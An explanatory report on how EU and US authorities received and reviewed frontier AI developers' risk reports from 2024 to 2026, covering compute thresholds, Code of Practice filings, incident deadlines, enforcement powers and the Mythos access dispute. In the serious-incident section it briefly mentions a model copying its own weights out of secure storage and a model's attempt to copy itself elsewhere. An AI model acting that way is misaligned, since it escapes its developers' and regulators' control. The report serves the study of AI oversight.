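# How regulators review frontier AI developers' submitted reports in practice, 2024 to 2026

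## What would count as technical review of a developer's report?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write, program, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A small number of companies develop them, and since 2024 those companies have sent public authorities a growing volume of documents about their models, from short notices that a model exists to long reports on its dangers and safeguards.

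In the European Union, developers send their reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. In the United States, two Commerce Department bodies have dealt with developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran a reporting scheme in 2024, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

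The authorities depend on developers for this information because only the developers have it. An outsider can't see how many chips a training run used, what the company's own tests found before release, or what its staff do with a model that nobody else can yet try. The regulator learns that a model will cross a legal threshold when the company reports it. The company can know this before training ends because it allocates computing power well in advance, according to Recital 112 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

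California's legislature gave a similar reason for acting. In the opening findings of SB 53, it noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting across the industry was not consistent or sufficient to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban may deter lying, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and someone still has to check the reports to discover either.

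### Who files what, and with whom

Some EU filings are legal duties for every provider of a "model with systemic risk", the AI Act's most capable class. Providers must notify the European Commission of such a model and report serious incidents. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties apply from 2 August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026; providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

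The other layer comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code of July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet the Act's duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory gives the AI Office two documents. The first is an unredacted Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. The second, submitted before each model's release, is a Model Report on that model's risks and safeguards.

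In California, by contrast, developers publish their safety frameworks and a transparency report for each new model on their own websites, and send only the more sensitive material to Cal OES.

| Who files | What | With whom | From | Duty or choice | In confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of models with systemic risk | Notification | European Commission (AI Office) | 2 August 2025 | Duty, within two weeks | Yes, though the Commission must publish a list of the models |
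| Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident reports | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Duty | Yes |
| Signatories of the Code of Practice | Safety and Security Framework, Model Reports | AI Office | 2 August 2025 | Choice to sign, commitment afterwards | Yes, with public summaries in some cases |
| Developers training above 10^26 operations | Reports on training and safety tests | BIS | 2024 (President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025) | Duty | Yes |
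| Developers with testing agreements | Access to models | CAISI | August 2024 | Choice | Yes, apart from results that CAISI publishes |
| Frontier developers | Critical safety incident reports | Cal OES | January 2026 | Duty, within 15 days of discovery | Yes |
| Large frontier developers (revenue above $500 million) | Internal-use risk summaries: catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Cal OES | January 2026 | Duty, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Yes |

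### How the compute thresholds work

Whether a developer has to file depends mostly on how much computation went into training. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products, and the Commission treats 10^23 training operations as a rough sign of one. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which *Article 51* of the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. California sets its threshold at 10^26, as the 2024 federal scheme did.

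A common estimate needs only the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model and the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data.

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from what training does with each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

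6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three times the EU threshold, so the provider has to notify the European Commission. It is also only about a third of the American threshold, so the model by itself triggers no requirement in California and would have triggered none under the 2024 federal threshold.

This training run would pass 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, but the two-week notification period described on the European Commission's *Article 52* page can start earlier, as soon as the provider knows the model will cross that threshold. The formula covers only the main training run, while SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that spent a further 6.4 × 10^25 operations on those would therefore reach California's threshold with the same model.

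A training-compute threshold determines which developers must report, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and the EU's threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Commission can change the threshold, but the consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations.

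Under the Act, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission must then accept or reject that argument, so on this one point it has to judge what a developer has told it.

### Receiving, checking and testing

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model files its notification and gives the figure 3.6 × 10^25. The authority can receive the notification without reading it. An official can then check that it is complete by confirming that it includes the figure and an account of how the company arrived at it. Neither step, however carefully done, gives the official a reason to believe the figure.

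Testing the number means estimating it by a different method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer one. According to a summary by the trade news site PPC Land, providers may estimate from the model's architecture, much as above, or from the hardware, and either estimate must be accurate within 30%.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and kept them 40% busy. Together they would perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second and need about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25. If the chip logs show 65 days, the two estimates support each other. If they show 100 days, the hardware estimate rises to 5.5 × 10^25, far outside the margin, and the reviewer should ask about a discrepancy that would have gone unnoticed without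 the calculation. There may be an innocent explanation, since the developer could have used the same chips for a failed run or for side experiments. A stricter reviewer would also want logs from the data-centre operator, because the developer's logs are self-reported too.

A reviewer can check compute figures with arithmetic, but the most important claims in a risk report are harder to check, such as the claim that a model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, or that its safeguards withstand a determined attacker. To test those, a reviewer needs access to the model, possibly with some safeguards off, and people who know the relevant field.

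### The climate precedent

Governments have already built a system for reviewing self-reported technical figures in climate policy. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), countries estimate their own greenhouse-gas emissions and submit an inventory. The UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention* (2014 version) set out the procedure for industrialised countries. The convention's secretariat first checks that the inventory is complete, on time and in the right format. A team of outside experts then reviews it. None may be a national of the country under review, and that country may neither nominate nor fund them. The experts send the country questions, may compare its data with authoritative outside sources, and on visits follow the "paper trail" from data collection to the reported emissions. If the country neither answers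 nor supplies the data they need, they must assume that it did not follow the reporting rules, and record this. The country sees provisional findings at the end of the review week and later comments on a draft, and the secretariat publishes the final report with any written comments from the country. The UNFCCC rules under the Paris Agreement, which now govern these inventories, keep the sequence of questions, draft findings, comments and a public report. In years when a country's fuller two-yearly report is not due, the secretariat conducts a "simplified review", checking completeness and consistency and leaving the rest to the next expert team. The UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) records that in 2025 the secretariat ran such checks on 41 countries, partly with automated tools, and flagged 7,712 points.

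The word "review", then, can mean much less than an expert examination. The same caution applies to AI law. Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" the incident reports that developers submit, but the law's list of definitions doesn't include the word.

The climate procedure is in some respects a lenient standard to apply to AI. The experts check a country's figures against its records and other data, but don't measure emissions themselves. The Paris rules describe the review as non-punitive and bar reviewers from judging whether a country's climate target is good enough. Reviewers in an AI equivalent would check whether a developer's claims are supported, and could leave open whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Trade secrets are also less of an obstacle than they might seem, because climate reviewers can see data that a country marks as confidential and must keep it secret even after their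 service ends.

Other differences make the standard harder to meet for AI. Climate reviewers use agreed methods for estimating emissions, but there is no agreed method for estimating the chance that a model helps to cause a catastrophe. A Paris review may take up to 12 months, by which time a developer may well have replaced the model. Reviews also need many people. UN Climate Change's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025) reports 225 experts for 29 reviews in half a year, or nearly eight per review. These are reasons to expect AI review to be quicker and rougher than climate review, but a report that has only been filed still hasn't been tested.

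### The six steps of review

On this model, technical review means that qualified people examine a submission, question it, test at least some of its claims and record a finding. The process has six steps, each of which should leave evidence that it took place.

1. Completeness check: an official confirms that every required part has arrived. Evidence: a dated acknowledgement that goes through the parts, or a list of gaps.
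2. Expert reading: people with the relevant training read the substance. Evidence: the names or qualifications of the readers, and a sign that they worked on this filing.
3. Written questions: the readers ask the developer about particular claims. Evidence: the questions themselves, or a specific account of them from either side.
4. Independent test: someone other than the developer checks at least one claim against the model, the underlying records or outside data. Evidence: a description of the method and the result.
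5. Written finding: the reviewers record which claims hold and which do not. Evidence: a dated document that reaches a conclusion about this submission.
6. Publication or required correction: the authority publishes its finding or makes the developer change something. Evidence: the published text, an order, or a revised filing that answers an objection.

Independent testing is the step most easily misunderstood. An authority may test a model thoroughly for its own purposes, but this tests the developer's report only if someone compares the results with the developer's claims. Similarly, a friendly meeting where officials ask good questions may be very useful, but without a written record of the questions and answers, nobody can later tell whether it was more than a courtesy call.

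Only a documented case can show that a step of technical review took place. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider, which would supply the written questions. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, which would supply the test. Neither these powers nor the AI Office's own account of what it does shows that either step happened.

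A lack of public evidence of review is harder to interpret, because nearly all of these filings are confidential. SB 53 exempts developers' reports to Cal OES from California's public-records law, and the office's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027. An official in Sacramento or Brussels could have questioned a developer closely without leaving any public record. Where there is no record, it is fair to conclude that no review is documented, but not that none took place.

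## What do developers send to the EU AI Office?

A developer that has signed the whole Code of Practice sends the AI Office four kinds of document about a model with systemic risk: a notification, a Safety and Security Framework, a Model Report and reports of any serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by expert groups led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the contents and deadlines of the last three. All four go through EU SEND, a secure platform that providers must use according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

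Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the compute example has no Framework yet, settles the computing budget on 1 February 2027 and releases the model on 1 September. Ignoring public holidays, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Latest date | What is due | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notification | Two weeks after the company knows that the model will cross the threshold |
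| 15 March 2027 | Company confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 March 2027 | AI Office has the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 September 2027 | AI Office has the Model Report | By release |
| 22 September 2027 | Full Model Report, if the company uses the permitted delay | Up to 15 business days late |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated Model Report | Every six months while the model is among the company's most capable |
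| 1 September 2028 | Company reassesses its Framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if problems appear |

The Commission would know about this model for more than six months before the developer had to submit a report on the model's risks. The Commission encourages informal contact with developers during training, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months without submitting one. The eventual report must describe that use, including any part the model played in developing or testing other models.

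### The notification

The notification can be very short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company gives its estimate of training compute to two significant figures, here 3.6 × 10^25, and describes how it calculated it. It doesn't have to describe the model's abilities or submit safety tests.

Companies should estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts, so the Commission may receive notice of a model that doesn't exist yet. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the company has to keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total is later on course to exceed the threshold. Further training by the same company, even after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a version the company fine-tunes is not a new model and doesn't need its own notification.

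A company can use the notification to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. To support this, the company should supply benchmark results or, for a model still in training, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model will use. Safeguards don't help the argument, because the Commission treats a model with dangerous abilities as a model with systemic risk even if it has good filters.

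In judging the argument, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and its actual or expected benchmark scores. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and it expects the state of the art to advance. The argument should therefore become easier to win over time if the threshold stays the same. A model trained with 3.6 times the threshold compute could once have been among the world's best but may now be well behind.

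The Commission must give reasons for its decision. Before rejecting the company's argument, it must send the company a draft of the decision, hear its response and let it see the file. These requirements come closer than anything else in the EU rules to guaranteeing that someone reads a filing closely. But neither the guidelines nor the European Commission's current text of Article 52 sets a deadline for the decision. The company's duties continue while it waits, so it has more reason than the Commission to want a quick answer. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end when the company learns of the decision. The company must notify again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been seriously wrong.

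If a company never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company for failing to notify.

### The Framework

The Framework covers the whole company, so much of it will stay the same from one model to the next. It centres on risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The Code of Practice requires signatories to define tiers for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has already reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate.

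Under the Code, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. A reviewer can ask whether the criteria make sense and whether the company followed them, but can't compare the result with a common limit, because the Code doesn't set one. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models, with only one of them breaching its own criteria.

A Framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains the four roles that the Code requires: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The study includes a detailed checklist. An official could go through such a checklist using only the Framework, but would need interviews or internal records to find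 out whether the people in those roles have any real influence over a release.

A company must send its Framework to the AI Office within five days of confirming it. Under the Code, a Framework is confirmed when it has passed the company's own approval process. Even if the company waits until two weeks before a model's release to confirm the Framework, the AI Office should have it about a week before the release.

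At least once a year after release, the company must assess whether its Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must record any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office any updated Framework, with a log of what changed and why, but it doesn't require the company to send the assessment, so the Office would have to ask for it.

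### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the company justifies its decision to release a particular model. The Code lists many things the report should contain, and a reader could check some of them without access to the model.

| What the report must contain | What a reader can check from the text | What takes more than the text |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model, its versions, training and uses, with the principles it should follow and its system prompt (standing instructions it receives before a conversation) | Whether the description covers every version on offer | Whether the model behaves as described, and whether training records match |
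| Detailed reasons for accepting the risks, with safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold | Whether the argument follows from the company's own risk tiers | Whether the model's abilities and safeguards are as the argument assumes |
| How the company identified and modelled the risks, with estimates before and after safeguards | Whether all four required risks appear, and whether the reasoning is consistent | Testing the model with and without its safeguards |
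| All evaluation results relevant to the risks, with methods, scoring and, where applicable, human comparisons | Weak test design, unfair comparisons, gaps in the evidence | Running the tests again and trying harder to bring out dangerous abilities |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Whether the scores fit those samples | Full logs, to see whether the samples are random |
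| Access and resources that internal and outside evaluators received | Whether they match the Code's guidance, such as 20 business days for most evaluations | Confirmation from the evaluators |
| Safety measures and their limitations | Whether the company admits known weaknesses | Trying to get round the measures |
| Security measures against theft of the model | Gaps compared with the Code's own list | Inspecting the company's systems |
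| Plans for developing the model over the next six months | Whether the plans are specific | Comparing them with what the company later does |
| Available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or reasons for having no outside evaluation | Whether the company's account agrees with the reports | Repeating some of the outside work |
| Technical changes that affect risk more widely, such as a new training method or model reasoning that people find harder to follow | Whether the explanation is clear and plausible | Access to the model and training records |

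A good reader could find serious faults in a report without access to the model. If a company concludes that its model gives little help to a would-be bioterrorist, but tested only whether it could answer textbook questions, the reader can see that the evidence is weak. It is much harder to tell from the report that a company ran a sensible test badly, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

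The five samples help a little. If an automated grader scores 10% of a model's answers wrongly, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five random samples will include none of the errors. With 50 samples, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The Code requires the company to provide a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks, but the Office must first read the report and see that it needs more.

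Companies must also keep full descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least 10 years and hand them over on request. The Code's transparency chapter, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, treats technical documentation similarly. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work.

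Outside evaluation is potentially the most useful part of the filing because someone other than the developer does the testing. The Code normally requires it. The company chooses the evaluators, but they must not depend on it financially or managerially. The company can go without them if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It can also do so if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

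That exception requires the earlier model to be a "safe reference model". For a model released since the Code came out, the developer must have completed a full risk assessment and judged the risks acceptable, the AI Office must have received the Model Report, and there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the risks unacceptable. The Office doesn't have to agree with the report or even have read it, so an unread report can help exempt a later model from outside evaluation, provided that the later model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and shows no sign of greater risk.

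### Late, updated and redacted reports

A company may submit its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. Meanwhile, the company must send an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risks and any technical changes that affect risk more widely. This report can leave out evaluation results, samples and the description of safeguards. The Office might therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for it during the model's first three weeks on the market.

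After release, a company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds. These grounds could include a serious incident, a near miss, new tools for the model or better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. The Code asks for the update within a reasonable time. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It has five business days after confirming the update to send it to the AI Office, so the changed model may be in use before the Office sees the revised report.

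A company can also skip a six-month update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and available tools haven't changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

The Code requires developers to send the AI Office an unredacted Framework. They may redact parts of a Model Report only where national security laws that bind them require it. They may not redact to protect commercial secrets, since the Office has a legal duty to keep the material confidential. The national security exception could matter a good deal, because an American developer might have to withhold the results of tests that drew on classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, which a reviewer would particularly want to see. Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail, to the extent that their size makes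 this necessary.

### Serious incidents

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, quotes from Article 55. The Code turns this into deadlines for an initial report, except in exceptional circumstances:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
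- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters) or the model copying them out of secure storage by itself;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights.

These periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty.

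The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of resolution, it must send a final report that includes a root cause analysis covering the model outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, so delays in adopting them also postpone the final report.

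Developers don't have to tell the AI Office about near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, unless they detect a pattern connected to a serious incident. This leaves out a lot of useful information, because a model's failed attempt to copy itself elsewhere might reveal as much about its dangers as a successful one.

Providers had no official form for these reports during the first three months of the duty. The Commission published one on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and its fields follow the Code's list. The Commission expected the form to promote "consistent and transparent" reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The Commission also assured companies that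 reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubted whether this would hold in practice. The Commission's more detailed draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems but not the duty on general-purpose models.

### Who has signed, and what the others send

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others will probably never have to file a Model Report, since the Commission expects the safety chapter to concern only a small number of providers. xAI was listed separately because it had signed only that chapter. It has therefore committed to sending Frameworks and Model Reports, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency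 and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025 (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). In April 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list of signatories.

Signing the Code is a fairly loose commitment. A company can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's FAQ on signing. The AI Office also promised not to treat a signatory as having broken the Code just because it didn't implement everything immediately.

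Companies that haven't signed the Code still owe notifications and incident reports, but instead of the Framework and Model Report, they must report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the Code's. These submissions have no fixed list of contents and no equivalent of the Code's deadlines, so a non-signatory could supply much less than a Model Report contains, or supply it later. The Commission warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the formal requests of August 2026 that the Office expects companies either to have signed or to have found another way of complying with all three chapters.

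### What the AI Office must do on receipt

The Code gives the AI Office no right to approve a model before release, and the Act doesn't oblige the Office to approve, answer or acknowledge a Model Report. A company can file the report and launch the model on the same day. If the Office objects to something in the report, it has to use its separate powers to demand information, test the model or order changes.

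Requiring approval would delay every release while officials read the report, and would make the Commission partly answerable for any harm an approved model later caused. But without approval, there is no point at which officials must read a report, and the release goes ahead even if nobody opens it.

The law does require some assessment beyond the ruling on a company's claim that its model poses no systemic risk. Under Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show other adequate means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission". For signatories, *Article 56*, as amended in July 2026, sets a more general duty: the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must regularly monitor and evaluate whether participants are achieving the Code's objectives. They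 would find this hard to do honestly without reading some Model Reports, but the article doesn't require them to read each report, question its developer or record a finding about it. They could in principle meet the duty with a general survey.

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first version. Web searches up to early December 2026 found no official list, and the European Commission's own page on Article 52 offers only its guidelines as a further resource. Protecting trade secrets might justify leaving out some details, but it seems unlikely to justify withholding every name. Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether a company has notified the Commission of a particular model or persuaded it that the model poses no systemic risk.

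## What has the AI Office done with these submissions?

From August 2025 to August 2026 the AI Office discussed developers' risk practices with them but had no power to compel anything. Since then it has also sent formal demands for information. No public record shows that it has tested a developer's claims, found a breach or fined anyone.

### A year of asking

Once the duties began on 2 August 2025, the Office could ask a company for more if a document was missing or unconvincing, but a company that refused risked no immediate fine. The Commission planned to spend the year working closely with providers, particularly signatories, to help them comply, according to a notice on EUbusiness.

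*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would also rely on "qualified alerts", which are warnings about systemic risk from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for about ten months of that year.

That left what the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues", a phrase that doesn't appear in the AI Act. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short FAQ about the change due in August 2026, the Office says that over the year it received information from providers and held these dialogues to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. It calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying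 questions, and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

The Office therefore uses the same conversation both to check a company and to help it. Its account names no companies, gives no meeting dates and includes no example of a question, so the public record doesn't show whether officials challenged weak tests in a Model Report or merely thanked the company for sending it.

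Some evidence from outside the Office indicates that the dialogues took place. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, saw that year's supervision at first hand and describes it as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August 2026, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, spoke of very close dialogue with some developers over the preceding months. Virkkunen also said that some companies had failed to answer informal questions about copyright. So, at least on copyright, the Commission asked developers specific questions before it could compel them to answer.

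The number of notifications, Frameworks and Model Reports the Office has received is not public. No count appears in its FAQ, in the European Commission's summary of a November meeting with the member states, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), or in the press and law-firm accounts of the first requests for information. Those sources also don't identify any practice that a developer changed because of a dialogue. The Office's phrase about improving providers' practices describes an aim, which it may well have achieved in places, but nobody outside can check.

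### The Signatory Taskforce

Besides talking with individual companies, the Office meets the signatories as a group. According to the European Commission's page about the Code, the signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently.

The Taskforce discussed risk-tier forecasts and harmful manipulation at its meeting on 27 March 2026. Both are difficult parts of a Framework, and manipulation is harder to measure than, for example, hacking skill.

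At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Office discussed how information about people's use of models and the models' real-world behaviour could support risk assessment after release and complement the tests companies run beforehand, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The participants also discussed web crawling and how copyright holders can reserve their rights. Five weeks later, the Office's first formal questions to developers covered monitoring after release, among other subjects. The Office may have used the July meeting to learn what it could reasonably ask.

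Meetings like these can produce common methods, which AI risk assessment badly needs, but they are of little use for reviewing a particular filing. The companies attending compete with each other, so none is likely to discuss the confidential parts of its Model Report there, and the Office could hardly question one company about its weaknesses in front of the others.

### The exchange over Mythos

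Outsiders can follow one dialogue from this period in some detail because it became a public dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had far-reaching hacking capabilities. It gave a small group of mainly American companies a preview so that they could fix weaknesses in their software, but didn't launch the model publicly, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

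It is unclear whether Anthropic owed the Office a Model Report during the limited release. A Code signatory owes one when a model goes on the EU market, and Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU when the Commission confirmed on 17 April that it was talking to the company. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic had committed to the Code and so had to assess and mitigate risks, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. No public record shows whether Anthropic sent a Model Report.

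On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, confirmed to a European Parliament committee that the talks had not produced access to Mythos. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, she nevertheless told the committee that "our analysis of the model" had found that it had significant capabilities, that its leap in hacking was linked to large gains in its other abilities, and that other models would soon follow. The Commission had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May, according to Sharecast News (2026). Later that month Regnier said the company had supplied "extensive information" on the risks, the Miami Herald reported.

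This is probably the best public evidence from the first year that the Office studied what a developer had told it, since somebody there understood the material well enough for the director to brief parliament on it. But the officials did not have access to the model, so they could work only from what Anthropic and others with access had reported. Sioli's conclusion about hacking agreed with Anthropic's own announcement, and the officials could not check whether the company had overstated the model's abilities or missed something worse.

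OpenAI offered the Commission its own hacking-capable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Parliament Magazine reported that OpenAI was sharing the model with the AI Office, but no published account describes what the Office did with it.

In June Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides still had to settle how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US Commerce Department then sent Anthropic an export-control order, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes, and the company disabled its most advanced models for all users. The Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to a report on Euronext.

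ENISA finally had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September, Regnier announced in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. It did not have Mythos 5.1, the newest version of Anthropic's model, according to Techzine. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission had explained which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The configuration matters a good deal because a test with all the safeguards on mostly measures the safeguards.

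No public record shows that the AI Office obtained access to Mythos. ENISA supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, so its test results may reach the officials who handle Anthropic's filings. The testing is thin evidence that the AI Act's system is at work, though The Next Web treats it as one of the first clear examples. Anthropic granted the access to a different agency, ENISA, after negotiations, and nobody has published a result or compared one with what the company reported.

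### The powers that began in August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained four powers over providers of general-purpose models and exercises them through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents the first three as an escalating sequence, each backed by fines.

| Power | What the Commission can do | What comes first | Known use by early December 2026 |
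|---|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand a provider's documents, or anything else it needs to assess compliance | Optional structured dialogue | Requests from August 2026 |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | Consultation of the AI Board. To check compliance, the information from Article 91 must also have proved insufficient. Optional structured dialogue before a demand for access | None on public record |
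| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For safeguards, an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. Optional structured dialogue | None on public record |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings and a chance for the provider to respond | None on public record |

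The Act lets the Office hold a structured dialogue with a company before sending it a request but never requires one, so the Office's preference for dialogue is its own policy.

According to the European Commission's text of Article 91, an information request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may submit the answers, but the company remains responsible for them. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if it needs information for its own work and gives good reasons.

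Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model reports that its model gives little help to someone building a biological weapon, and an official finds the supporting tests weak. The Office could first demand the full test logs. If the logs were insufficient, it could consult the AI Board and ask for access to the model so that experts could try harder to bring out the dangerous ability. It could also open an evaluation to investigate systemic risk without waiting for the logs to prove insufficient, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission could order the company to add safeguards only if the evaluation raised serious concern.

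Under the last condition, the Commission can't order a developer to reduce a systemic risk based on an alarming Model Report alone; it also needs an evaluation. An authority that never tests models therefore gives up this power, as well as the chance to check what developers report.

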